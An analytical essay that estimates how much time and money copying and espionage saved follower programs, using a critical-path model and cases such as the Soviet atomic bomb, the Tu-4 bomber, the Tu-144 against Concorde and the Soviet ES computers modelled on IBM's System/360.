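# How Much Copying and Espionage Saved Follower Programs, from Soviet Aircraft to AI Models

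## What copying can save a follower, and what it costs

A country or company that is behind in a technology (the follower) can develop it alone or copy from whoever is ahead (the leader). Engineers can reverse-engineer a bought or captured product, taking it apart to learn how its makers designed and built it. Spies can steal drawings, test data or samples. In AI, developers train one model on the outputs of another, and a thief could steal a trained model's weights, the learned numbers that, with the code to run them, make up the model. The best-known cases of copying include Soviet copies of American bombers and IBM computers. Estimates of how much copying saved differ widely, partly because people mean different things by "saved".

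A follower can save time, money and dead ends. Time saved is the date at which the follower would have had the capability on its own, minus the date at which it had it with the copied material. Cost saved is the spending on research and development that copying made unnecessary, before subtracting what the follower paid to get the material and put it to use. The saving in dead ends is easy to overlook, since it consists of failures that never happen. During the Second World War the United States built three separate plants to enrich uranium, each using a different process, and one process turned out far better than the others. Soviet scientists who knew which one could skip the rest, according to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a study by the staff of the congressional committee for the American program. (In the event they skipped little. The Soviet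 Union was in such a hurry that it pursued every path anyway, the historian David Holloway recalls in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018).)

A follower first needs agents, couriers and purchases to acquire the material, and time to decide whether it is genuine. A British report concluding that an atomic bomb was feasible reached Moscow in October 1941, when the German army was approaching the city. The secret police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, suspected a trap, and Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who would lead the Soviet program, first saw the report about a year later. The follower also faces an absorption cost, which is the time, money and staff needed to understand, adapt and manufacture what it has copied. Meanwhile, the leader keeps developing new designs, while the copy is based on the design as it was when stolen. A follower that copies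 every generation and needs four years each time will therefore stay four years behind, however little it spends.

### Time saved and the critical path

The time a follower saves by copying equals the time it would have spent on the critical-path steps it can skip, minus the time it spends acquiring, understanding and adapting the material. The critical path is the chain of steps that determines when a program finishes. Other work has slack, so finishing it sooner does not make the program finish sooner.

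As an example with invented numbers, suppose a follower wants a new fighter aircraft and lacks both a radar and an engine. Two teams develop them in parallel, and the aircraft then needs a year of flight-testing with both installed. The radar would take nine years, six of research and three of engineering, and the engine would take eight and a half. At the start, an agent delivers the leader's complete radar design. This saves the radar team five years of research but adds a year of checking the drawings and adapting them to parts that local factories can make.

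| | Alone | With the stolen radar design |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Radar ready | 9 years | 5 years |
| Engine ready | 8.5 years | 8.5 years |
| Joint flight-testing | 1 year | 1 year |
| Aircraft finished | 10 years | 9.5 years |

The theft spared five years of research, or four after the year of adaptation, and the aircraft arrives six months earlier. The radar was on the critical path only until its schedule dropped below the engine's. Written out, if the radar takes R years, the engine E, and the theft removes s years of radar work while adding a years of absorption, then

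time saved = max(R, E) − max(R − s + a, E).

With these numbers, the theft saves 9 − 8.5 years, or six months. A theft that spared all six years of radar research would not have delivered the aircraft any sooner, because the engine would still have taken 8.5 years. If the engine had needed nine years or more, the theft would have saved no time.

Copying the radar saves money whether or not the radar was the bottleneck. If the radar team costs $40 million a year, the gross saving is $200 million. After spending $40 million on the year of adaptation and, say, $10 million on the spying, the follower is still $150 million better off. It can also move radar engineers to the engine, though it is doubtful how much they would help there. So an official can truthfully report a large saving from a theft that barely changed when the weapon entered service.

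The engine in this example is a complementary input, something a design needs to be useful but does not contain. Machine tools, special materials and computing power are often complementary inputs too.

### Absorptive capacity

The example allowed one year for adapting the radar design. A team that had never built a radar would need longer, and might never manage it. The management scholars Cohen and Levinthal (1990) gave the standard explanation in *Absorptive Capacity*. They defined a firm's absorptive capacity as its ability to recognize the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it commercially, and argued that this depends largely on what the firm already knows. Their evidence included a psychology finding that students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned a second language, LISP, much more effectively than beginners did. They also cited research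 that found firms with their own laboratories make better use of discoveries made elsewhere. On this view, research gives a firm new knowledge and also helps it use other people's.

Cohen and Levinthal doubted that a firm could gain this ability just by hiring. New technical staff take a long time to become useful, because much of what they need to know concerns the firm's own routines, equipment and needs. They also described "lockout", in which a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field loses the ability to tell which new developments matter. The longer it waits, the more it must spend to get back in, and in the extreme case it never returns.

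Their statistical test was indirect. It examined whether firms' research spending responds to the incentive to learn from outsiders, but did not measure how long copying takes. The idea is therefore more useful for identifying which followers will struggle than for predicting how many years they will be delayed. The threshold may also have risen. The political scientists Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue that weapons have become much harder to copy as they have grown more complex.

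Copying should save the most time for followers with moderate absorptive capacity, who could have done the work themselves, but slowly or with many wrong turns. Followers with very little absorptive capacity cannot use stolen designs, and those with nearly as much as the leader can use them easily but would soon have reached the same point alone.

### Tacit knowledge and the Fogbank case

Some of what a follower needs is tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people hold through practice and that documents do not record. In one striking example, a country had to recover tacit knowledge that it had once had itself.

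In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American nuclear warheads, began a program to refurbish the W76, a warhead carried on submarines. It needed a secret material code-named Fogbank, which American plants had last made in the 1980s. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the NNSA had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who understood production had retired or left. The old plant was gone, apart from a pilot plant that could make small test quantities.

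Managers listed Fogbank among the program's highest risks from the start. But they turned down an easier substitute, partly because the Navy preferred a material with a record in nuclear tests and partly because they were confident they could make Fogbank again, having made it before. In its review of an earlier warhead, the agency had warned against assuming that "we did it before so we can do it again". Managers planned to open a new plant in March 2005 and allow two years for trial runs, but the plant opened about a year late. In March 2007 the NNSA discovered problems in the final batches, and a crash effort called "Code Blue" failed to solve them in time. The first refurbished warhead slipped from September 2007 to September 2008.

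GAO put the cost overrun at $69 million. Less than a third of that, $22 million, went to solving the production problems and so relearning the process itself. Another $23 million went to developing the substitute after all, and $24 million to keeping the assembly plant and its technicians ready while they had nothing to assemble.

Staff had reconstructed the process for making Fogbank from historical documents, according to a Los Alamos journal article quoted in The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*. The popular site Historic Mysteries reports that the original material contained an important impurity, which the new process removed. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile*, a post by a group critical of the weapons laboratories, points to the same explanation in the Los Alamos article. If that is right, the old recipe worked partly for a reason that its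 users had not written down.

Fogbank is an imperfect measure of what tacit knowledge is worth, though, because GAO also blamed management for an unrealistic construction schedule, a dispute over safety rules, and too little use of the pilot plant. GAO noted that the one-year delay in opening the plant matched the program's one-year delay almost exactly, as one would expect if the plant was on the critical path. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation interpreted GAO's findings to mean that poor planning mattered at least as much as the missing workforce. In answers the center published, the NNSA said that retirements had complicated the restart and that it had since solved every production problem.

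Even so, the NNSA was about as well placed as any copier could be. It had legal access to every surviving record, a pilot plant and the original warheads. A foreign service that stole the Fogbank files would have had neither the plant nor the warheads.

Other plants left better records. Teams at Rocky Flats, a now-closed factory that built thousands of plutonium cores for warheads, documented every process in detail. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) reports that it still uses those records in making decisions decades later. How much knowledge stays tacit depends partly on how carefully the makers wrote things down, which a thief can't control.

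### What imitation costs ordinary firms

The best-known source of numbers from more than one case is *Imitation Costs and Patents* (1981), a survey by the economists Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner. It covered 48 new products from major chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the northeastern United States. Rivals had already imitated 34 of the products. For the other 14, the innovating firms estimated how much imitation would cost and how long it would take. Imitation cost included everything from applied research to building the factory and starting up production and marketing. Imitation time ran from the start of the imitator's research to the day its product went on sale.

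Mansfield reports in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that imitation cost, on average, about 65% as much as the innovation and took about 70% as long, but both ratios varied widely. About half the products had a cost ratio below 40% or above 90%, and about half had a time ratio below 40% or above 100%, where a ratio above 100% means the copy took longer than the original. For roughly one product in seven, imitating was no cheaper than innovating. Mansfield attributed many of those cases to the innovator's superior know-how, which came from making related products and was not in its patents. Products that cost more to imitate also tended to take longer to imitate, and a survey of Swiss firms, *Innovation Versus Imitation* (1991), found the same link.

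Patents gave limited protection against imitation. Firms estimated that patents raised imitation costs by a median of 11%, and rivals imitated 60% of the successful patented products within four years.

These ratios do not transfer directly to espionage. The imitators worked legally, without stolen blueprints, so a spy might do better. But they were also established companies in the same industries, well equipped to use what they learned, and a backward state industry might do much worse. The cost figure also includes factories and start-up, which a copier has to pay for however good its information is. This probably helps explain why the average saving was only about a third.

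Mansfield and his colleagues compared the imitator with the innovator, but the time a follower saves depends on how long it would have taken without copying. If the leader took five years and the follower's copy took three and a half, the ratio is 70%. If the follower would have needed eight years alone, copying saved it four and a half years.

### The Soviet bomb, and why all such figures are guesses

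The Soviet atomic bomb is the usual example of how much time espionage can save. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist with the British mission at Los Alamos, gave Moscow a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested on August 29, 1949, followed that design. The usual estimate of the saving is one to two years. MiGFlug's *The Spy Who Gave Stalin the Bomb*, a popular account, attributes that range to historians, and the military-history site Weapons and Warfare also gives it. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy said at least 18 months. Holloway put the saving at "months or even years", according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), and in 2018 he said only that Soviet physicists could have managed without the intelligence, though more slowly. Fuchs's description did not help with some of the worst bottlenecks. In August 1945 the Soviet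 Union did not know where it would get its uranium, and later it had to shut its first plutonium production reactor for a year. Kurchatov reckoned that a hundred tons of uranium oxide, which a Soviet team found hidden in a German town, had saved a year on an earlier experimental reactor. One shipment of raw material may thus have saved roughly as much time on that step as historians credit to all the spies together.

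Each of these figures is the gap between when the Soviets tested a bomb, in 1949, and when they would have tested one without spies. Estimators have to guess the second date, and the guess largely determines the answer. In *How Long Until Armageddon?*, the historian Gordin collected American forecasts from the years before the Soviet test. None of them explicitly allowed for espionage, so they are in effect guesses about a follower working alone. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American project, told the Senate in November 1945 that the Soviets would need 15 to 20 years if they worked in complete secrecy. Taken literally, that implies a saving of more than a decade. The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz expected a bomb around 1951, which implies a saving of about two years. Senator Arthur Vandenberg at first thought two years might be enough, which implies a negative saving,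 since the Soviets took longer than that even with spies.

The forecasters also disagreed, often without noticing, about what they were forecasting. Gordin points out that "having a bomb" could mean a working reactor, a first test, a stockpile, or a means of delivery. A theft may bring one of these forward by years and another hardly at all. Espionage also shouldn't get credit for the knowledge that a bomb would work, which helped any follower a good deal but was public after Hiroshima.

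These estimates leave so much room for judgment that the estimator's interests matter. Intelligence officers' careers depend on how valuable the material they obtain appears to be. Victims have reasons to describe their losses as grave, especially during a prosecution or a search for someone to blame. The Joint Committee printed its study in April 1951, within weeks of the conviction of Julius and Ethel Rosenberg for conspiring to pass defense secrets to Moscow, and called its estimate of 18 months a minimum. It argued that the American project would have been at least that far ahead had it known early in the war what the Soviets knew by the end of 1945. But that is an estimate of the information's value to the United States, with American factories and uranium, and the Soviet Union did not necessarily gain the same amount.

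Agencies seeking money also influence the baseline. Gordin notes that the US Air Force, which would deliver nuclear weapons, predicted an early Soviet bomb, while the Navy, perhaps fearing obsolescence, predicted a late one. The Fogbank trouble was also used in budget arguments. According to Nuclear Watch New Mexico, which had strong reasons to oppose new warheads, people cited the trouble as grounds for designing and building them.

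The follower's engineers, by contrast, tend to understate what espionage saved, since crediting the spies would reduce their own credit. Some are also sincerely mistaken. Kurchatov could not reveal where his information came from, and Holloway says that many Soviet scientists believed another group had been working on the same problem, while Kurchatov gained a reputation for remarkable intuition. When the files opened around the end of the Soviet Union, people who thought they had done the work themselves learned otherwise. Kurchatov, who had always known, wrote to Mikhail Pervukhin, a Communist Party official, that espionage had let the program bypass "many very labor-intensive phases" of the problem. Few people could compare the stolen papers with the work they replaced, and even Kurchatov had a motive for praising the papers, since he wanted more of them.

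## Soviet aircraft and missiles copied from the West, 1944–1978

Soviet engineers had the American originals in their workshops when they developed two of their best-known copies, the Tu-4 bomber and the K-13 missile. Both went into mass production. For the Tu-144 supersonic airliner, Soviet agents stole papers about Concorde while its British and French makers were still developing it. The Tu-144 first flew two months before Concorde but carried passengers for only seven months.

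### The Tu-4 bomber

Boeing's B-29 Superfortress entered combat in June 1944. It was the heaviest bomber yet built, with pressurized cabins and remote-controlled guns, and the program cost about $3 billion, more than the Manhattan Project. The Soviet Union asked for 120 B-29s as wartime aid and received none. On July 29, 1944, a B-29 damaged in a raid on Manchuria landed at Vladivostok. Two more landed there later, and a fourth crashed nearby. The Soviet Union was not yet at war with Japan, so it interned the crews. It later smuggled them out through Iran but kept the aircraft.

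The designer Andrei Tupolev was already working on a bomber of his own, the "64". According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), it had similar characteristics to the B-29 and was planned to carry 4,000 kg over 6,500 km. But Walter Boyne, a former director of the National Air and Space Museum, writes in *Carbon Copy Bomber* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2009) that the "64" was behind schedule and lacked essential bombing and navigation equipment. In June 1945 Stalin ordered Tupolev to copy the B-29 instead, and gave him two years.

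Stalin wanted an exact copy because a change to one part would force changes to others. Tupolev had his own reason to comply, because he knew that Beria might treat any alteration as treason. The secret police had arrested him in 1937 on an absurd charge of selling an aircraft design to the Germans. His staff took one B-29 apart, kept a second for reference, flew the third and salvaged parts from the wreck. They measured, photographed and weighed every piece. Mike's Research's *Soviet Tupolev Tu-4 Bomber* (2023) reports that the work produced 105,000 drawings and involved 900 factories and research institutes.

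Soviet engineers could not copy every part of the B-29 exactly. Its aluminum skin was a sixteenth of an inch (1.5875 mm) thick, but Soviet mills rolled sheet in metric sizes. Engineers worked out how strong each part needed to be and chose a slightly thicker or thinner sheet, between 0.8 and 1.8 mm. They still kept the aircraft's weight within one percent of the target. Factories also had to make alloys that were new to them, as Warfare History Network notes, and imitate American plastics, synthetic fabrics and lubricants. Boyne considers the electronics the biggest challenge, above all the gun-aiming General Electric analog computers, which needed intricate parts and switches unknown to Soviet industry.

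The engine was less of a problem. Soviet factories had for years built engines under license from Wright, which made the B-29's engines, and they had a suitable one of their own, the ASh-73TK. Without the expertise gained from that earlier, legal transfer, they would have had no engine ready for even a perfect copy of the airframe.

The first Tu-4 flew on May 19, 1947, 23 months after the order. According to MiGFlug's *Tupolev Tu-4*, a post by a company that sells jet flights, the bomber entered large-scale service in 1949, and factories built 847. The Soviet air force therefore had the bomber in quantity about five years after the Americans first used theirs in combat.

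Boyne argues that without the Tu-4 the Soviet Union could not have delivered its nuclear weapons "for many years". He was a retired US Air Force colonel writing for an association that supports the service. The B-29 gave Tupolev a complete set of equipment that already worked together, which he needed more than an airframe design, since his own "64" offered about the same performance on paper. It also gave him a specification that nobody could dispute, so when suppliers lobbied for their own products or methods, he could point to the Boeing sample and refuse. Copying saved roughly the extra time Soviet industry would have needed to develop comparable radar, navigation and gun-control equipment for the "64". Boyne does not estimate that time, but several years is plausible.

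By Boyne's account, the Soviet Union spent more on the Tu-4 than on any earlier aviation project, and workers at the main factory in Kazan put in 12 to 14 hours a day, seven days a week. Much of the money went to new tooling, materials and skills, which an original bomber of the same class would also have required and which had uses beyond the Tu-4. Boyne thinks the most important result was a modern aircraft industry, from the design bureaus down to the smallest parts supplier.

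### The K-13 missile

In 1958, during fighting between Taiwan and China, a Taiwanese F-86 fighter fired an American Sidewinder, a heat-seeking missile, at a Chinese MiG-17. The missile hit but failed to explode, and the Chinese found it lodged in the fuselage. According to the EurAsian Times, Chinese engineers promptly took it to the Soviets. In another account, Moscow learned of the missile later and obtained one only after some wrangling.

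Soviet engineers were already making air-to-air missiles, but theirs were more complicated than the Sidewinder. According to Amusing Planet's *How The Soviets Stole And Copied The American Sidewinder Missile* (2024), they were impressed by its modular design, which made it easier to build and use. It also had a much smaller gyroscope in its heat-seeking head, and better steering and stabilization, than Soviet missiles. The Soviet copy, the K-13, was in service by 1961, about three years after the recovery of a Sidewinder.

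Gennadiy Sokolovskiy, later chief engineer at Vympel, the bureau that made the K-13, called the Sidewinder "a university offering a course in missile construction technology". He said it had also changed how his team approached producing later missiles. This praise is more convincing from an engineer than it would be from an intelligence officer. But it doesn't show how many years the copying saved, and part of the benefit went to missiles other than the K-13.

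Air & Space Magazine's *Sidewinder* gives a different origin, saying that the Soviets worked from stolen plans and copied them so faithfully that the K-13 had the same part numbers. Such plans may have come from Stig Wennerström, a Swedish colonel later convicted of spying, who had negotiated Sweden's purchase of the Sidewinder and leaked information about it. But matching part numbers would not prove that the Soviets had plans, because manufacturers mark numbers on parts as well as on drawings. The Soviets may have had both the missile and some of the paperwork, in which case each would have made the other more useful.

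### The race to fly a supersonic airliner

In November 1962 Britain and France agreed to build Concorde, an airliner that would cruise at twice the speed of sound. A Soviet aviation magazine had already published a concept for the Tu-144 in January of that year. In July 1963 the Council of Ministers, the Soviet cabinet, approved the project. According to FlightGlobal, the government told Tupolev's bureau that its aircraft must fly before Concorde, though Concorde had started earlier. Alexei Tupolev, Andrei's son, led the design team and could borrow over 1,000 specialists from other aircraft programs.

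Workers finished the Tu-144 prototype in Moscow in mid-1968, took it apart, moved it by road to the test airfield at Zhukovsky and reassembled it by October. It first flew on December 31, 1968, and Concorde first flew on March 2, 1969. The two looked so alike that Western newspapers called the Soviet aircraft "Concordski", and many people assumed it was a copy.

### What Soviet agents took, and when

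The strongest evidence that the Soviet Union stole Concorde plans comes from two arrests in France. On February 1, 1965, French counterintelligence officers arrested Sergei Pavlov, who ran the Paris office of the Soviet airline Aeroflot, at a restaurant where he had been due to meet a contact. He was carrying plans of Concorde's landing gear and brakes and, according to some accounts, its airframe. France deported him. In March 1977, French officers arrested Sergei Fabiew, who had worked with Soviet military intelligence since 1962. In messages later decoded, Moscow congratulated him on obtaining the complete plans of Concorde. A court sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

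The messages are good evidence that Fabiew delivered something valuable, but the claim that the plans were "complete" came from his employer. He reportedly obtained them in the mid-1960s, when the prototype was at an early stage, so even a full set would have left out most of what Concorde's engineers learned by building and testing it.

Klein (2016), in *The Cold War Race to Build the Concorde*, describes a wider operation that used paid informants and French Communists inside the Toulouse factory that built Concorde. Klein also cites a declassified CIA report on couriers who carried microfilm east in toothpaste tubes. These accounts are consistent with the arrests, but they do not show which drawings reached Tupolev's engineers.

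The claim that gets the most attention is that one spy, code-named Ace, gave the KGB 90,000 pages. *Professor Unmasks Russian Spy Who Stole the Secrets of Concorde* (Farber, The Times, 2023) reports on a British television documentary that featured the claim. The film identified Ace with the help of a Harvard historian who had studied the papers of Vasili Mitrokhin, a KGB archivist who defected. *Top 3 Successes of Soviet Economic Espionage*, in The Moscow Times, credits the number to an earlier BBC report, from 1999.

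The spy known as Ace probably existed, but his 90,000 pages covered other aircraft as well as Concorde. A press report reposted in Slashdot's *How the Concorde Plans Were Secretly Given To the Russians* says they included two subsonic airliners, the Super VC-10 and the Lockheed L-1011, and The Moscow Times also mentions other aircraft. Accounts disagree about where Ace worked. Klein places him at the British Aircraft Corporation, which built Concorde with the French, while others say he was an engineer at an airline, British European Airways. An airline engineer would probably have seen specifications and manuals more often than the factory's working drawings.

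The date of a theft matters more than the number of pages taken, because stolen plans can influence a prototype only if they arrive before its designers freeze the design. Tupolev's team must have frozen the Tu-144's design well before they finished building the prototype in mid-1968, and they had probably settled the general layout by June 1965, when the Soviet Union showed a model in Paris. Another clue to the timing is a MiG-21 fighter that Soviet engineers fitted with a wing like the Tu-144's. It flew in 1968, too late for its results to affect the prototype.

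Pavlov's papers came early enough to help, and Fabiew's probably did too, but most of Ace's did not. According to the report on Slashdot, the KGB recruited him in 1967, and Farber dates the deliveries to the 1970s. His material could have helped Tupolev's team with the heavily redesigned production version, but hardly with the first flight.

### Copy or convergence

Klein credits the spy ring with letting the Soviets catch up and fly first. The rival explanation is that engineers designing an airliner for Mach 2, twice the speed of sound, arrived at similar shapes because they faced the same physics. The reference page *Tupolev Tu-144* traces much of the design to the Tu-125 and Tu-135, two supersonic bombers that Tupolev's bureau had studied but never built. The bureau's engineers had learned from them about airframe heating, engine inlets and aerodynamics at such speeds.

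Convergence does not explain every similarity between the Tu-144 and Concorde. Early versions of the Tu-144 followed the Tu-135, which had canards, small extra wings near the nose. The prototype, like Concorde, had neither canards nor a horizontal tail. The aviation journalist David Kaminski-Morrow calls the missing tail a radical departure from earlier Soviet designs and has no doubt that Concorde influenced it. But an aircraft's outline is the easiest thing to copy without a spy, since a photograph or an exhibition model is enough. Stolen drawings would be more likely to leave traces in the details, where the two aircraft differed considerably.

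| | Tu-144 | Concorde |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wing | Prototype had a curved delta wing without Concorde's camber; production aircraft had a new double delta and retractable canards | Curved delta wing with conical camber, a shaping of its surface |
| Engines | Early versions needed afterburners, which burn extra fuel in the exhaust, throughout supersonic cruise | Cruised at supersonic speed without afterburners |
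| Air intakes | About twice as long as Concorde's | Shorter, with computers adjusting their shape |
| Cabin cooling | Cooling turbines, which added to the noise | Fuel absorbed the heat |
| Engine control | No equivalent of the electronic system that Concorde used | Electronic system from the British firm Lucas |
| Stopping | Braking parachute | Carbon brakes |

Jean Rech, an engineer at Sud Aviation, Concorde's French builder, thought the Tu-144's intakes were so long because its designers misunderstood how to smooth the airflow. Rech worked for a competitor, but Tupolev's bureau did later plan to shorten the intakes by ten feet. If he was right, the Soviet team either lacked Concorde's intake data or didn't believe it. The Tu-144 also needed a parachute to stop, even though Pavlov was carrying brake plans in 1965. Concorde's advantage in braking came from its carbon brakes, which probably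 came too late to be in those plans.

The production Tu-144 also had features that Concorde lacked. Its canards added lift near the nose, which reduced the landing speed. NASA pilots who flew a modified Tu-144 in the 1990s found flight characteristics that *A Qualitative Piloted Evaluation of the Tupolev Tu-144 Supersonic Transport* (Rivers, Jackson and colleagues, 2000) called unique. Tupolev's team evidently borrowed Concorde's general layout but did most of the engineering themselves.

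### How much time the theft could have saved

The Tu-144 first flew only two months before Concorde, so espionage needed to save just over two months to decide which flew first. It may well have done so, but several other things could also have made the difference, including the borrowed specialists and the order to put winning the race ahead of almost everything else.

Concorde's delays made a larger difference. *The Supersonic Transport Race*, a then-secret CIA report from March 1967, forecast that Concorde would fly in February 1968 and the Tu-144 possibly by the end of 1967. Both were late. Concorde slipped by more than a year while its makers fixed problems and tested components more thoroughly. Had it flown on schedule, it would have beaten the Tu-144 by ten months, and the stolen papers would seem much less useful.

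Espionage is less likely to have saved years on the Tu-144 prototype. The Tu-144 took about five and a half years from approval to first flight, and Concorde took a little over six from the Anglo-French agreement. The Soviets already had the bomber studies, and a suitable engine first ran in July 1964, long before the aircraft was built. Plans for Concorde's landing gear and airframe could have spared the design office some work and a few dead ends. That would have saved some months, perhaps a year if the plans were as complete as Moscow thought.

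Copying and espionage saved the Soviet Union no time in developing a commercially viable Mach 2 airliner, because it never had one. The CIA had anticipated this. The Soviets advertised a range of 3,500 miles with 121 passengers for the Tu-144, but the agency reported Western estimates as low as 1,800 miles with a full load. The Tu-144 carried paying passengers on only one route, from Moscow to Alma-Ata in Kazakhstan, which was about 1,900 miles long.

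### Why the Tu-144 failed in service

The Tu-144's main weakness was its engine. A Soviet design study concluded that a supersonic airliner could burn at most 1.2 kg of fuel an hour for each kilogram of thrust while cruising. The prototype's engine, the only one available in time, burned 1.58 kg, about a third more, and the version in the first production aircraft burned 1.81 kg. Only a later model, the Tu-144D, had an engine that nearly met the target, and it went into service after passenger flights had ended. Even the Tu-144D could fly only 5,330 km with a full load, compared with 6,470 km for Concorde.

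The airframe also had problems. Tupolev's engineers machined its parts from huge slabs of aluminum, some more than 19 meters long. People praised the method as advanced at the time, but hidden flaws in the metal could start cracks, and nothing in the structure stopped them from spreading. In a 1976 ground test, when the aircraft was already carrying mail, an airframe cracked at 70% of the load it was supposed to withstand in flight.

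A Tu-144 had also broken up in front of the crowd at the Paris Air Show on June 3, 1973, killing its crew of six and eight people on the ground. Investigators never settled on a cause. One theory is that the pilot swerved to avoid a French Mirage fighter sent up to photograph the Tu-144's canards, which would mean that the French were spying on the follower program. In a 1998 documentary (transcript reposted in Bell 1999), the French investigator Jean Forestier admitted that nobody had warned the Soviet crew about the Mirage. Other accounts blame the crew for attempting unrehearsed maneuvers to outdo Concorde. Iosif Fridlyander, a Soviet expert on aluminum alloys, blamed defects in the metal, and one of the aircraft's designers wrote that it broke up under less than its design load.

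A former spy suggested on British television in 1981 that the West had fed the Soviets false information about Concorde, which might have contributed to the crash. None of the technical explanations for the crash depends on this claim, but the risk of planted errors does add to the work of using stolen plans.

The Tu-144 began passenger flights on November 1, 1977, nearly two years after Concorde, and flew once a week. The cabin was so loud that passengers two seats apart passed notes. In 102 cargo and passenger flights totaling 181 hours, crews and mechanics counted more than 226 failures, 80 of them in the air. Alexei Tupolev and two deputy ministers had to inspect the aircraft in person before each scheduled departure. On one flight in January 1978, more than 20 systems failed and an alarm siren would not switch off, so the navigator muffled it with a passenger's pillow. That May, a new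 Tu-144D caught fire on a test flight and crash-landed, killing two of the crew. The 55th and last passenger flight was on June 1, 1978.

Alexander Pukhov, one of the Tu-144's engineers, later said that the aircraft had been "ten or even fifteen years ahead of its time" and beyond what the country could do. Soviet industry had built the airframe and engines quickly, but it could not make them efficient or reliable in the time available. Even if Concorde's plans described the finished parts well enough, Soviet engineers still needed years of testing and factories that could make the electronics.

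The parts Soviet officials tried to buy in the West are good evidence of what they still lacked. On December 22, 1976, the Soviet licensing agency signed a contract with Lucas Aerospace for fuel controls for the Tu-144's engine, according to Hansard (1977), the record of the British Parliament. One member of Parliament put the order at £10 million. Soviet officials also asked a designer of Concorde's engine control system for help with electronic controls, according to the web page *Tu 144D*.

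The sale needed government approval, and ministers said in Hansard's *USSR Contracts* that they would withhold it if they saw strategic objections. Winston Churchill, a Conservative member and grandson of the wartime prime minister, asked whether the parts could extend the range of the Backfire, a Soviet bomber with a similar engine. A defense minister replied in Hansard that the parts were incompatible with the bomber and would not increase its range even after considerable modification. A second British firm was discussing a contract that February. Hansard records that by November 7, 1977, six days after passenger flights began, the trade minister knew of no continuing negotiations. Later accounts say that Britain refused to sell the engine-control computers because it feared they would end up in bombers.

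## The Soviet ES computers modelled on IBM's System/360, 1967–1990s

The electronics that Tupolev's bureau tried to buy in Britain were a weak point across Soviet industry. In 1970 Soviet factories built about 800 computers and American ones about 16,000, according to the CIA's *Production of Computers in the USSR* (1971). By then the Soviet government had decided to copy IBM, the American market leader. From 1972 the Soviet Union and its allies produced a family of computers designed to run programs written for IBM's System/360. The Soviet Union and Bulgaria had built nearly 17,000 of them by the time production ended in the 1990s. The makers called the family ES, from the Russian for "Unified System", but Western analysts usually called it Ryad, the Russian for "row".

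### What the Soviets copied

In 1964 IBM announced System/360, a range of computers, from small to very large, that could all run the same programs because they shared an architecture. An architecture defines the instructions a program can use, the format in which the machine stores data, and the rules for connecting equipment such as disk drives. A manufacturer can build quite different circuits to the same architecture, and the programs will still run.

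Soviet engineers copied the System/360's architecture but designed most of the rest themselves. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) found that no ES model exactly matched an IBM one in its arithmetic and storage. IBM had used hybrid circuits, which combine separate components on a small base. The ES designers used integrated circuits, each on a single chip, which Soviet industry had modelled on an American series. The two kinds of circuit ran at different speeds, which made IBM's microcode practically useless to the ES designers. Microcode is the lowest layer of software, and it carries out each instruction as a series of small steps. The designers of the ES-1020, the smallest Soviet model, eventually wrote their own, but they may have tried to use IBM's beforehand, which would help explain why the first machines failed.

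East Germany tried to copy more of the hardware. According to the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computers* (1977), East German engineers took apart, measured and analyzed IBM parts for the ES-1040, and needed at least 7,000 man-years to reach production prototypes. The agency's 1980 report credits them with more originality, because the circuit board it examined did not appear to come from any Western design. The ES-1040 was the most IBM-compatible of the early models. It ran an unmodified IBM operating system, whereas Hungarian engineers failed to run a System/360 program on an ES-1020.

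### Manuals, machines and espionage

Much of the information was public. IBM had to supply manuals and software to customers worldwide, and V. K. Levin, who was the program's deputy chief designer, writes in *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers* (Russian Virtual Computer Museum) that Soviet bookshops sold translations of some of the manuals. The Soviets also owned some IBM computers legally, which entitled them to take part in SHARE, a group in which IBM customers exchanged programs. The CIA concluded in 1980 that technical documents, both public and proprietary, had helped the ES designers more than studying IBM machines had.

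The number of machines the designers had to study is less clear. The CIA believed that the Soviet Union had secretly acquired an unknown number of System/360 computers in the mid-to-late 1960s and then began copying them. Levin describes a shortage. His institute sent programmers to East Germany in 1970 to use an IBM machine, and it started up its first System/360, a licensed second-hand one, in 1971. Both accounts could be true if other organizations held the smuggled machines.

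The designers needed espionage least for the architecture, which IBM had published, though it is impossible to put a percentage on each channel. The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* (1973) judged that secretly acquired machines and documents had probably reduced the time and effort of building a prototype. But having a machine to inspect did not ease the move from the laboratory to mass production. The agency later expected the Soviets to rely more on spying, because IBM was moving parts of its operating systems into proprietary microcode.

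### Why the planners chose IBM

In the mid-1960s the Soviet Union had more than a dozen computer models in production or close to it, and few could run each other's programs. Users also modified their machines, so even two computers of the same model might not be compatible. In 1966 the Ministry of Radio Industry asked for plans for a family of compatible computers. It turned first to Sergei Lebedev's institute in Moscow. Lebedev had designed the BESM-6, one of the fastest computers in the world.

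Lebedev's institute showed little interest. Levin recalls that Lebedev, in written comments in 1967, argued that large and small computers would work on different kinds of problem, so nobody would need to move programs between them. He wanted powerful machines that many users could reach through terminals, along with more minicomputers. His institute also had a better machine for its own purposes, the BESM-6. Kuzminskiy (2023) points out that the ES computers were slower than the BESM-6 at first and were not intended specifically for scientific work.

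Lebedev's view made sense for scientists, who wrote many of their own programs. But the planners wanted computers for factories, ministries and statistical offices, which needed standard software that the Soviet Union hardly had. On January 27, 1967, the commission on the new family, headed by the mathematician Anatoly Dorodnitsyn, recommended the IBM architecture so that Soviet users could run IBM programs. In 1969 Dorodnitsyn said that the country's stock of software was about equal to America's in 1960. This account comes from the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family* by Victor Przhijalkovskiy, who designed the ES-1020 and later ran the whole program. The planners also hoped that using IBM's architecture would save the cost of developing a new design and let them reach mass production sooner.

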